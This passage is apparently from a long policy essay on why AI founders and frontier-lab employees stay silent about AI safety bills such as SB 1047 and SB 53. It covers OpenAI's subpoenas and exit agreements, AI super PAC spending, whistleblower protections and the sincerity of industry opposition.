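The same month, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI. It demanded, among other things, his private messages about SB 53. Other nonprofits critical of OpenAI had also received subpoenas, including the Midas Project, a small watchdog. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and that OpenAI wanted to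 know who was funding its critics. Encode denied receiving money from Musk. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the subpoenas and said that doing so might put his career at risk.

Kwon's explanation could account for questions about Musk, but it does much less to explain a demand for messages about a state bill. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (TechCrunch, 2025) reports that many nonprofit leaders would speak to the publication only anonymously because they feared retaliation against their groups.

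This is good evidence of fear among advocates. Founders are in a different position because few of them file briefs in lawsuits against OpenAI, and OpenAI wants many of them as customers. A founder might still conclude from Calvin's story that campaigning for a bill can lead to lawyers reading the campaigner's messages.

### Leading the Future and the Bores race

In August 2025, some of the investors who fought SB 1047 helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network wants light regulation under a single national standard. It says it supports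 AI regulation but believes Congress should lead.

The network's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. It spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores had once worked for the data company Palantir and, by his own account, quit over its work on immigration enforcement. An attack ad in January 2026 claimed that he had made his money building technology for the immigration authorities. Bores called the claim false. He warned that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

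A rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million to help Bores. Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money went to elections. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million to support Bores. Outside spending on the race passed $40 million, more than on any other House primary that year.

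Leading the Future helped defeat Bores in June. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

After that the AI networks grew cautious. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, on Sledge's count. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle. The most they spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Together with cryptocurrency groups, which had pioneered the method, they spent about $250 million. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money the two industries put into competitive races went to losing candidates. Altman had already said in October that AI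 money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left.

All of this money went toward helping or hurting politicians. It matters to founders only because some of the donors also decide which startups get funded, and founders can see how those donors treat a legislator who crosses them. The donors have less reason to punish a founder, though, because defeating a legislator removes a vote, while refusing to fund a good startup mostly means missing a good investment. Founders also saw in the Bores race that rich people in their own industry would spend heavily on the other side.

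### A former partner's criticism

John O'Farrell, the first general partner a16z hired, criticised his old firm in *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* (O'Farrell, 2026), published in The New York Times on 11 June 2026, less than two weeks before the primary. He wrote that Leading the Future had raised over $125 million to intimidate politicians, and described its message to other legislators as "Touch A.I. regulation, and we will come for you, too." He also rejected Public First's spending, and thought the industry should pay for things such as AI courses for politicians and the public.

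O'Farrell granted that his former partners' fear was reasonable, since bad regulation could hobble a useful technology and politicians had often handled technology badly. He called them friends and said his criticism was not personal.

O'Farrell's essay shows that at least one prominent venture capitalist was willing to break with his firm publicly after leaving it. Leading the Future did not yet exist when he worked there, so the essay doesn't show that he held back before he left. He had also worked in three startups and would have been well placed to describe investors pressuring founders over regulation. He doesn't mention any such pressure, but he was writing about elections and may not have thought it relevant.

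### The missing founder

There appears to be no documented case of a founder losing a funding round, a customer or a place in an accelerator for supporting an AI safety law. No founder seems to have told a reporter, even anonymously, that they kept quiet for fear of investors.

Such losses would be hard to detect. A founder whose emails go unanswered cannot tell whether the cause was their support for a bill or a weak product, and a founder who hides an opinion from investors has reason to hide the fear as well. But journalists covering these fights did find frightened or discreet people who were not founders. Lovely quoted an anonymous researcher at a leading AI company, and the nonprofit leaders spoke to TechCrunch. If the fear were common among founders, journalists would probably have found a few of them by now. The lack of cases is some evidence against widespread retaliation, and weaker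 evidence that founders don't worry about it.

Founders on both sides also usually stayed silent. NVCA counted more than 4,200 Californian AI startups that had raised money between 2020 and August 2024. The roughly 130 founders who signed Y Combinator's letter against the bill equal about 3 percent of that number. Nearly all the others stayed quiet even though speaking against the bill could have pleased the investors who opposed it, so fear of those investors can't be the main reason for founders' silence.

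### One founder's decision

A hypothetical founder thinks a bill like SB 1047 would do some good, but she needs to raise money within nine months. Her shares will be worth $3 million if the round succeeds and nothing if it fails. She guesses that endorsing the bill would raise the chance of failure by one percentage point, because one of the investors she plans to approach dislikes the bill. Her expected loss from endorsing it is 1 percent of $3 million, or $30,000.

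She has to weigh this cost against the chance that her endorsement changes the outcome. If that chance is *q* and she values the bill becoming law at *B*, endorsing is worth it when *q* × *B* is more than $30,000. If *q* is one in 100,000, *B* has to exceed $3 billion. No law is worth that much to her personally. This one might be worth that much to the country, since $3 billion is less than $10 per American, and she might believe the bill would make a disaster noticeably less likely. A public-spirited founder could therefore still endorse it, though she would be risking her employees' jobs as well as her own money.

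The answer depends heavily on the founder. Someone who is already rich or whose company is profitable risks almost nothing. Someone whose support would surprise the governor might have a *q* of one in 1,000, which lowers the required value to $30 million. This suggests that public supporters will mostly be wealthy or well established, as Musk and Notion are.

Even without a hostile investor, the founder still has to read the bill and perhaps pay a lawyer to check her statement, at a cost of, say, $2,000. With *q* back at one in 100,000, the law must be worth $200 million to her to justify that cost, so many founders would stay silent even if they had nobody to fear.

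The investor makes more difference to which side speaks publicly. A founder who mildly dislikes the bill has the same tiny chance of affecting it as a supporter does. But signing takes her only a few minutes, because her accelerator has already written the letter, and it may please the people who fund her. Even if founders were evenly divided, the public lists would therefore lean towards opposition. How far depends on the one percentage point assumed in this example, and nobody has measured the real figure.

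## What keeps laboratory employees from speaking?

Employees of frontier laboratories have signed contracts with the company they might want to criticise, and much of their pay comes as shares in it. Some also stay quiet to protect whatever chance they have of changing how their company builds its models.

### Contracts, shares and visas

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee from revealing the company's private information, usually even after they leave. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that uses only public facts. An employee bound only by a confidentiality agreement can still say that SB 1047 was a good bill, but they may not be able to say why if the reason is a test result they saw at work.

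Companies usually hand over shares gradually, and the shares an employee has already earned are called vested equity. Suppose a company promises a researcher $4 million of shares over four years. After two years, $2 million has vested. If the company then fires her for something she said, she normally keeps the vested shares but loses the other $2 million and her salary. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, most of OpenAI's staff work "at will", which means the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason.

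Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell before it lists on the stock market. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026, had about $700,000 of shares that he could not sell until after the listing and a further waiting period, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘I’m just stuck’*. The morning after he announced his departure, he posted that the frontier laboratories were overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell when they could. He spoke out despite holding these shares and hoping to sell data to the same laboratories through a business he was starting. But his criticism was about money, and it may be harder to criticize a company's safety work.

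Foreign researchers may have more to lose by speaking. Someone on an H-1B, the usual American visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Many companies also have communications rules that let only certain staff talk to journalists. Even if an employee says they are speaking for themselves, the headline will probably name their employer. No laboratory employee appears to have publicly blamed a visa or a communications rule for their silence on legislation, so how much either matters is a guess.

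### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 several safety researchers left OpenAI, and former employees were saying very little about the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox found that one reason was an agreement OpenAI asked departing employees to sign, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, according to a passage of her report quoted by Willison (2024). The researcher in the example above would have risked the $2 million she had already earned.

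In an ordinary severance deal, a company pays extra for a promise of silence. OpenAI instead threatened to take back earlier pay. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. Most former employees gave in. When one refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling his shares and told him it could prevent him from selling them, according to extracts in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

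Daniel Kokotajlo also refused to sign. He risked nearly $2 million by doing so, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He estimated that this was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. But Hasnain quotes a letter, obtained by Vox and signed by Kwon, that told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their shares. Gizmodo reported that Altman's signature was on related documents.

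The signatures don't prove that Altman knew, since executives sign many papers they have not read closely. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused him in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge and involvement, according to Fortune (2025). By then Markov had joined Anthropic, a competitor, and the declaration was part of a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

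On 23 May, within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also promised to remove those terms from its standard exit papers. CNBC reported that the terms would still apply where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

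In July, former employees asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's confidentiality agreements. The agreements seemed to them to require staff to get permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such conversations. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, explains that a federal rule forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to keep people from reporting securities violations to the SEC.

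The exit agreements are the clearest proof that a laboratory used money to keep people quiet. They barred criticism of OpenAI, so a former employee could probably have praised a bill, but might have lost their shares for saying that the company could not be trusted without one. The silence of former OpenAI staff before May 2024 is therefore almost no evidence of their opinions. Comparing their statements before and after they left would not reveal hidden views either, since most had agreed not to criticise the company.

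### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former laboratory employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues" (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024).

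The signers asked AI companies for four commitments. Companies would not ban criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with vested equity. They would set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would let staff raise concerns publicly as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They would also not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signers accepted that, once a proper anonymous process existed, employees should try it first.

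Eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including six of the eight former employees but only one of the five current ones, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI all stayed anonymous. That is what one would expect if people feared their employer, although thirteen people are too few to prove much. Two former OpenAI employees also withheld their names, so leaving had not removed every reason for caution.

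The letter asked companies for promises and took no position on any bill. Kokotajlo later publicly supported SB 1047, partly for its whistleblower protections. He told The Markup that Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India in 2022 without approval, and that the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

### Influence from inside

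Some employees stayed quiet for reasons that had little to do with contracts. Gladstone AI, which the US State Department had commissioned to study AI risks, collected private remarks from laboratory staff for *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report published that March. The report drew on conversations with more than 200 people over thirteen months, but many of them worked for governments, cloud providers or safety organisations. The laboratory employees came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*.

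One of the laboratory employees told Gladstone that their laboratory took a lax approach to safety because it did not want to slow down. Another said that their laboratory expected to build human-level AI soon but had no adequate way to contain it. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told TIME that many of these employees thought they would probably lose their influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly.

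Harris called the project a "de-facto clearing house" for worried researchers, and contented researchers had much less reason to talk to Gladstone. Gladstone also wanted a new federal agency to license AI development, and it chose which remarks to print. The remarks TIME quotes are about safety inside the laboratories, and a researcher who thinks her laboratory is careless may want better managers rather than a new regulator.

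Still, the reasoning Harris described makes sense. A safety researcher who stays might persuade managers to delay a release or run another test. If she criticises the company publicly, they may stop inviting her to the meetings where they make those decisions, and someone less worried may take her place. Her name on a letter to the governor would probably change nothing. So she could care deeply about safety, want the bill to pass, and still decide to say nothing.

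An employee who stays quiet to protect her influence may never find a good moment to use it, because after each compromise she still has some left to protect. Staying quiet also lets her keep her salary and shares, which is a reason to be suspicious of her argument for silence even when she sincerely believes it.

Jan Leike's experience counts against the argument that researchers can do more for safety by working quietly inside a laboratory. Few safety researchers had ever had a better position inside one. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to the team he led with Ilya Sutskever, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company disbanded the team a year later, after both men had announced they were leaving. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024)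 describes a pattern at technology companies, in which executives lose interest in such a team and cut its funding, some of its members speak out, and the company dissolves it. But this evidence is one-sided, because a researcher who quietly talks managers out of a dangerous release usually cannot tell anyone.

Employees may also fear punishments that are hard to prove. One insider told the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit, that they expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" if they used official channels. Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. AIWI published both remarks in a 2025 campaign document, *Call on AI Companies*, and had an interest in choosing the more negative ones. The fear is still plausible, because laboratories restrict their most sensitive projects to people who need to know about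 them. A manager can leave a critic out without explaining why, and the critic cannot tell whether it was a punishment.

Loyalty probably matters too, though there is less evidence for it. An employee who says publicly that a laboratory neglects safety is also criticising friends who work on safety there, and may reduce the value of their shares. Other employees may not think much about these subjects. Ho suspected that most of his former colleagues did not dwell on whether their company was worth its price, and many may think even less about state legislation.

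### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken a law. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) uses a hypothetical case to show why this is a problem for AI. A company discovers that users can trick its new model into planning cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars of damage. Under pressure from competitors, it adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee tells a government agency, and the company fires her. It is unclear whether the company has broken any law, so she may have no legal claim. If she knows that beforehand, she may decide not to report.

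An employee could try to bring her complaint under another area of law. If the company had misled investors, for example, she could go to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. But it paid out only $60 million in its 2025 financial year, a steep fall according to Debevoise.

SB 53 would only partly help her. According to a summary by Plural, a legislation tracker, it protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Tens of millions of dollars is far below that, so she would probably have no protection for reporting the danger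 unless the attacks could also kill or injure enough people.

A laboratory employee might do better by reporting her company's false statements. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety plans and forbids them to mislead the public about whether they do. Some dangerous conduct that was legal before 2026 is now illegal, and covered employees can safely report it.

But SB 53 covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not protect an engineer on another team who sees the same test results. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group. "Illusion" is too strong a word for the employees the law does cover. According to National Law Review, the largest companies must give them an anonymous way to report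 concerns internally and update them monthly on the investigation. A court can also make a company that retaliates pay their legal fees. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of employee reports, which should give some idea of how many people use the law.

A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of its own rules. Employees can report a developer's failure to assess and reduce severe risks when it breaches the Act, and the EU opened a secure tool for such reports in November 2025. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance when the public faces imminent danger.

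Three Republican and three Democratic US senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect workers who report serious dangers to public safety, public health or national security, even when the company has broken no law. It would also protect reports about weak security that could let outsiders steal a model. Companies could not enforce contracts that sign away these rights. OpenAI had promised to change its own paperwork, but that promise did not bind other companies. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay. The bill covers reports made to government officials or inside the company, but not to journalists or campaign groups.

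Bullock and Arnold thought in mid-2025 that the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. A year later the Senate had only sent it to a committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. If Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Reporting a danger and endorsing a bill

All of these laws protect people who disclose information about a danger or a violation. An employee who signs a letter supporting a bill usually discloses no such information, so whistleblower law doesn't protect them, however dangerous they think the technology is.

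An older part of California's Labor Code is more useful because it forbids employers to control their employees' political activities or threaten to dismiss them over their politics. It is less clear how far this protects an employee who campaigns for a bill that their employer opposes. The law would also be hard to use against a manager who gave the best projects to someone else.

As a result, the public can hear employees' opinions but often not their evidence. A researcher may be free to say that the law should require safety tests, and may be able to tell the attorney general in confidence about a test that went badly. But she usually cannot tell a newspaper about that test, even though it might be her best argument for the requirement.

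### Company channels

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. When AIWI began campaigning in July 2025 for companies to publish their policies, none of the other five companies it was following had done so.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, asked companies about their whistleblowing policies that year. OpenAI said it accepted anonymous reports and that its investigators could look into senior managers without asking permission. xAI said it did not publish its policy, that staff could not report anonymously, and that management had to approve an investigation before it began. Both said they banned dismissing employees for reporting, but only OpenAI said it also banned excluding them from meetings or information, which is harder to prove than dismissal. OpenAI also said it still had confidentiality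 clauses that could limit some public statements, though not reports to regulators. These answers are the companies' own descriptions and do not show how either company treats people who complain.

Anthropic was preparing to publish its whistleblowing policy in December 2025 when OpenAI updated its own, a move The Information described as one-upping Anthropic. The publication Transformer had criticized OpenAI for running its reporting channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against any complaint. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, wanted companies to go further and publish how many reports they received and what came of them. OpenAI had not agreed to do so by December 2025.

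Koch also told Transformer that one AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, although AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the launch. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. Koch is the only source for this account, and the company may have objected to how the campaign approached its staff. But an employee who heard the story would probably not feel encouraged to ask about the policy.

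Employees probably learn more from what happens to their colleagues than from a policy. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not for her objections. She denied the accusation. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues cannot tell who is right, so those colleagues may decide to be careful about speaking up.

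OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers became a political issue that autumn. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in October to protect whistleblowers. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treated the firings as proof that companies could not police themselves. Koch helps whistleblowers for a living, so he is not a neutral judge, and a firing is not proof of retaliation.

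### The companies' reasons

Laboratories have good reasons to keep some things secret. A departing employee could give a competitor the results of years of research, and a detailed public account of how a model helps to make a weapon could help someone make one. Gladstone's report is often cited on the employees' side, but it also strengthens the case for secrecy. It said that many technical staff privately thought their laboratories could not withstand a sustained attempt at theft by a skilled attacker. Bullock and Arnold favour whistleblower protection but accept that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees take secrets to competitors.

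OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections on these grounds, according to The Information. Yet Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about SB 1047's whistleblower section in their long letters against the bill. Anthropic did criticise that section, in the same letter that gave the bill guarded support. By mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold had seen no substantial industry resistance to the federal bill.

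Companies also have reasons to present a single public position on policy. A legislator negotiating an amendment may mistake an engineer's opinion for a statement of what the company will accept. A company preparing to sell shares to the public must be careful about what its staff say about it. Colleagues may also argue more openly in meetings if they trust each other not to tell journalists what was said.

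These are sensible reasons for a company to control who speaks on its behalf, but much weaker reasons to stop employees from speaking when they make clear that the views are their own. These reasons cannot justify OpenAI's old exit agreement, which banned even criticism based on public facts.

### Where management favours regulation

If employees avoid contradicting their managers, those who oppose regulation should be the quiet ones at a company that supports it. Anthropic has been such a company since it endorsed SB 53, and xAI was one when Musk backed SB 1047. OpenAI has moved closer to that position. In September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, including independent assessment and tests before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It also supported mandatory outside audits (CBS News, *OpenAI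 backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), so an OpenAI researcher who thinks such audits are useless now disagrees with management.

There appears to be no public case of a laboratory punishing an employee for opposing a safety law, or of an employee admitting, even anonymously, to hiding such opposition. This is only weak evidence that neither happens, because journalists have mostly looked for frightened safety researchers, and an employee who thinks regulation is a mistake has no obvious equivalent of AIWI to contact. Anthropic may also have few such employees, since anyone who strongly dislikes AI regulation has a good reason to work elsewhere.

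By September 2024, an Anthropic employee who publicly opposed SB 1047 would have had to contradict the chief executive. The absence of Anthropic employees among the bill's critics is therefore poor evidence that everyone there supported it. For the same reason, an OpenAI employee's signature on that month's letter supporting the bill is better evidence of conviction than an Anthropic employee's.

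## Is public opposition sincere, and is public support?

Someone who fears an AI disaster can still have good reasons to oppose a law meant to prevent one. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but says it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. This doesn't suggest that Bullock secretly supports the bill or opposes regulation in general. Opponents of SB 1047 deserve to have their reasons considered in the same way, and many of them put those reasons in writing.

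### Open models

Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Meta did this with its Llama models, and many opponents of SB 1047 feared the bill would end the practice.

The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, explained in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that a developer cannot shut down a copy of a model that someone else has downloaded. An early version of the bill required developers to be able to shut down a covered model and everything derived from it. A coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) added that open models had been essential to safety research, which would matter a good deal to someone worried about AI.

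By July, Wiener had exempted copies outside the developer's possession from the shutdown rule. Fei-Fei Li's (2024) description was therefore out of date when she wrote in Fortune in August that the "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community".

A stronger form of the objection still applies after the amendment. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a dangerous customer, but one that publishes the weights has only the safeguards it trained into the model, which users can often remove. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm would therefore have restricted open releases more. The law should work that way if a model could really help someone make a biological weapon. But an opponent who doubts the danger, or who is more afraid of a few companies controlling all the best models, can honestly disagree.

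### Vague duties and unready standards

Andrew Ng wrote that he had read the draft carefully and found it "ambiguous and very hard to follow" (Ng, *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*). The draft required developers to swear to a description of the harms their model might reasonably cause, though leading researchers could not agree on what those harms were. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every imaginable risk, making the sworn descriptions useless to the state. The legislature removed the oath in August, which should have ended the fear of prison.

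Ng also worried that a jury might decide, years later, that safeguards that had seemed sensible were not "reasonable". This worry also applies to the final text, which required "reasonable care". But Wiener pointed out that negligence law already exposes developers to that risk. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported the bill, told Li that developers would have to take reasonable precautions against a short list of very severe harms, not predict every use of a model.

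The strongest objection was that standards were premature. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, then found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. In July 2024, the company warned the legislature that state agencies might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe (Anthropic, 2024). Lovely retorted that AI companies recommend waiting to regulate but never recommend waiting to build more powerful models. That charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't help a state agency decide which tests to require.

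Anthropic wanted companies to write their own safety plans, and to share liability if a catastrophe happened and a poor plan had contributed to it. But the threat of a lawsuit is least effective at deterring the largest disasters, because a company worth $50 billion can't pay for $500 billion in damage.

### Startups and the cost threshold

Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that the $100 million floor would not protect startups, because many had already raised more than that to train models. It also noted that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year, and pointed to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" that would now cover a phone.

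The comparison is weak, because a covered model had to meet a $100 million cost threshold as well as be large. If computing gets cheaper, a startup can train a bigger model without reaching that threshold. And a company that can spend $100 million on one model can probably afford an audit. The firm had a stronger argument about startups that modify other companies' models, since the draft set no minimum cost for that work. The legislature added a $10 million minimum later in August.

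### What Li, Ng and LeCun wanted instead

Li wrote that she was "not anti-AI governance" and offered to work with Wiener on a different law. She complained that SB 1047 ignored bias and deepfakes. Ng wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. He said he would welcome a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography, common standards for labelling AI-generated content, and more money for safety research. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that without open models "AI start-ups will just die", along with academic research on large models.

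LeCun, Li and Ng all had a financial interest. LeCun worked for Meta, which published open models, Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's startup, and Ng invests in AI companies. But their objections are specific and consistent with the laws they said they preferred, and nothing suggests that any of them privately approved of Wiener's bill. They worried about different harms than Wiener did, so his amendments were unlikely to win them over. Yoshua Bengio, whose scientific standing equals LeCun's, called the same bill "technically sound" in Fortune (2024) nine days after Li's article appeared there.

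Opponents' interests are a reason to check their arguments against the bill's text. Li's claim about the kill switch fails that check, but her concern that universities would suffer if companies published fewer models passes it.

### One public record, two explanations

If 30 of 1,000 founders sign a letter against a bill, the letter doesn't show how many of the 1,000 oppose it. Perhaps 600 dislike the bill and 30 of them sign. Or perhaps only 200 dislike it and 20 of them sign, while 10 of the 800 who like it sign to please an investor. An anonymous poll would find 60 percent opposed in the first case and 20 percent in the second, but only if founders trust that nobody can trace their answers and those who reply resemble those who don't.

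In the summer of 2024, an anonymous researcher at a leading AI company wrote to Lovely that safety colleagues there seemed "broadly supportive" of SB 1047 and "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". This is one person's impression of colleagues who work on safety, so it is little evidence of what the rest of the staff thought. But the public record would miss private support of this kind.

Opponents' responses to amendments are a less reliable test of sincerity than they seem. They are most informative when opponents have said what they would accept, but people who reject a bill's whole design can honestly oppose every version of it. The AI Alliance asked for changes to the early draft, including limiting developers' duties to models they control, yet it still asked for a veto after the legislature amended the bill. Its first recommendation had been to regulate how people use AI instead of how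 companies develop it, and no amendment did that. Several Democrats in Congress likewise credited the August changes but still objected to the bill's "underlying construct" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

Statements by people who have left a company are also hard to interpret. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo endorsed SB 1047 after leaving OpenAI, but they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company, so they probably favoured regulation more than the colleagues who stayed. Someone who criticised a bill while working at a laboratory and praised it soon after leaving would be convincing evidence of insincere opposition, but no such person seems to have come forward.

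### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic is the best test of the amendments, because it said in advance what it wanted. In a July letter to the legislature, Anthropic said it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised support if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic had proposed, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if the legislature made only some. In August, Amodei judged the new text about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version (Anthropic, 2024).

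| Anthropic's request in July | What the legislature did in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved some powers to another agency |
| Remove the references to perjury | Removed them |
| Restrict enforcement before any harm occurs | Narrowed it, but let the attorney general seek court orders |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept the limit of 72 hours |
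| Drop identity checks on customers who rent computing power | Kept them |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Left them broader than Anthropic wanted |

Anthropic got about half of what it asked for and moved about halfway toward supporting the bill. Amodei told Newsom that the company was "not certain" the bill's benefits outweighed its costs, and he never quite asked him to sign it. A sincere but conditional supporter would behave this way, but so could a company that wanted credit for supporting regulation while making the rules less burdensome for itself. Most of Anthropic's requests would have made things easier for the company.

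The requests fit less well with a plan to hurt competitors. Anthropic wanted a higher threshold for companies that modify existing models, which would have spared smaller firms. It also wanted to drop the customer checks required of cloud providers. In his letter, Amodei gave another motive, which makes particular sense for someone who fears AI. He thought one of the worst outcomes for the field would be for people to associate safety regulation with burdensome or illogical rules.

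Anthropic later got more of what it wanted in SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure and has the 15-day reporting period that Anthropic proposed in 2024. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" SB 1047. That is much harsher than Amodei's 2024 letter to Newsom. The letter may have been more favourable than the company's real view, or Anthropic may have found it easier to criticise SB 1047 after the bill had failed.

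### OpenAI's calls for regulation

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models and that independent experts should audit them. Fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required audits but not a licence.

OpenAI argued that Washington should make these rules. In the company's letter, Jason Kwon supported the aim of safe development, but wrote that federal agencies had the expertise to handle risks such as biological weapons, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists (OpenAI, 2024). He left subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring to the states. To show that Congress was already acting, he named three bills that OpenAI supported, none of which would have required the company to test anything. He wrote that one backed a federal AI safety institute, another widened access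 to research resources, and the third paid for AI education.

Saunders and Kokotajlo replied the next day in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). They called the federal proposals "woefully inadequate" and said that OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be in good faith. They wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed. They also pointed out that OpenAI had threatened to leave Europe over the AI Act but then stayed.

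Their best argument was that Congress could override California's law whenever it passed a better one. A preference for federal rules is therefore a weak reason to block a state law, unless that law would make Congress less likely to act. More than two years later, Congress has not passed a frontier safety law.

Saunders and Kokotajlo were less fair in suggesting that OpenAI's opposition cast doubt on its voluntary safety commitments, which they said covered most of what the bill required. A company can intend to keep a promise and still not want a court to fine it for falling short. They also quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", but he wrote that in a 2015 email, before OpenAI existed.

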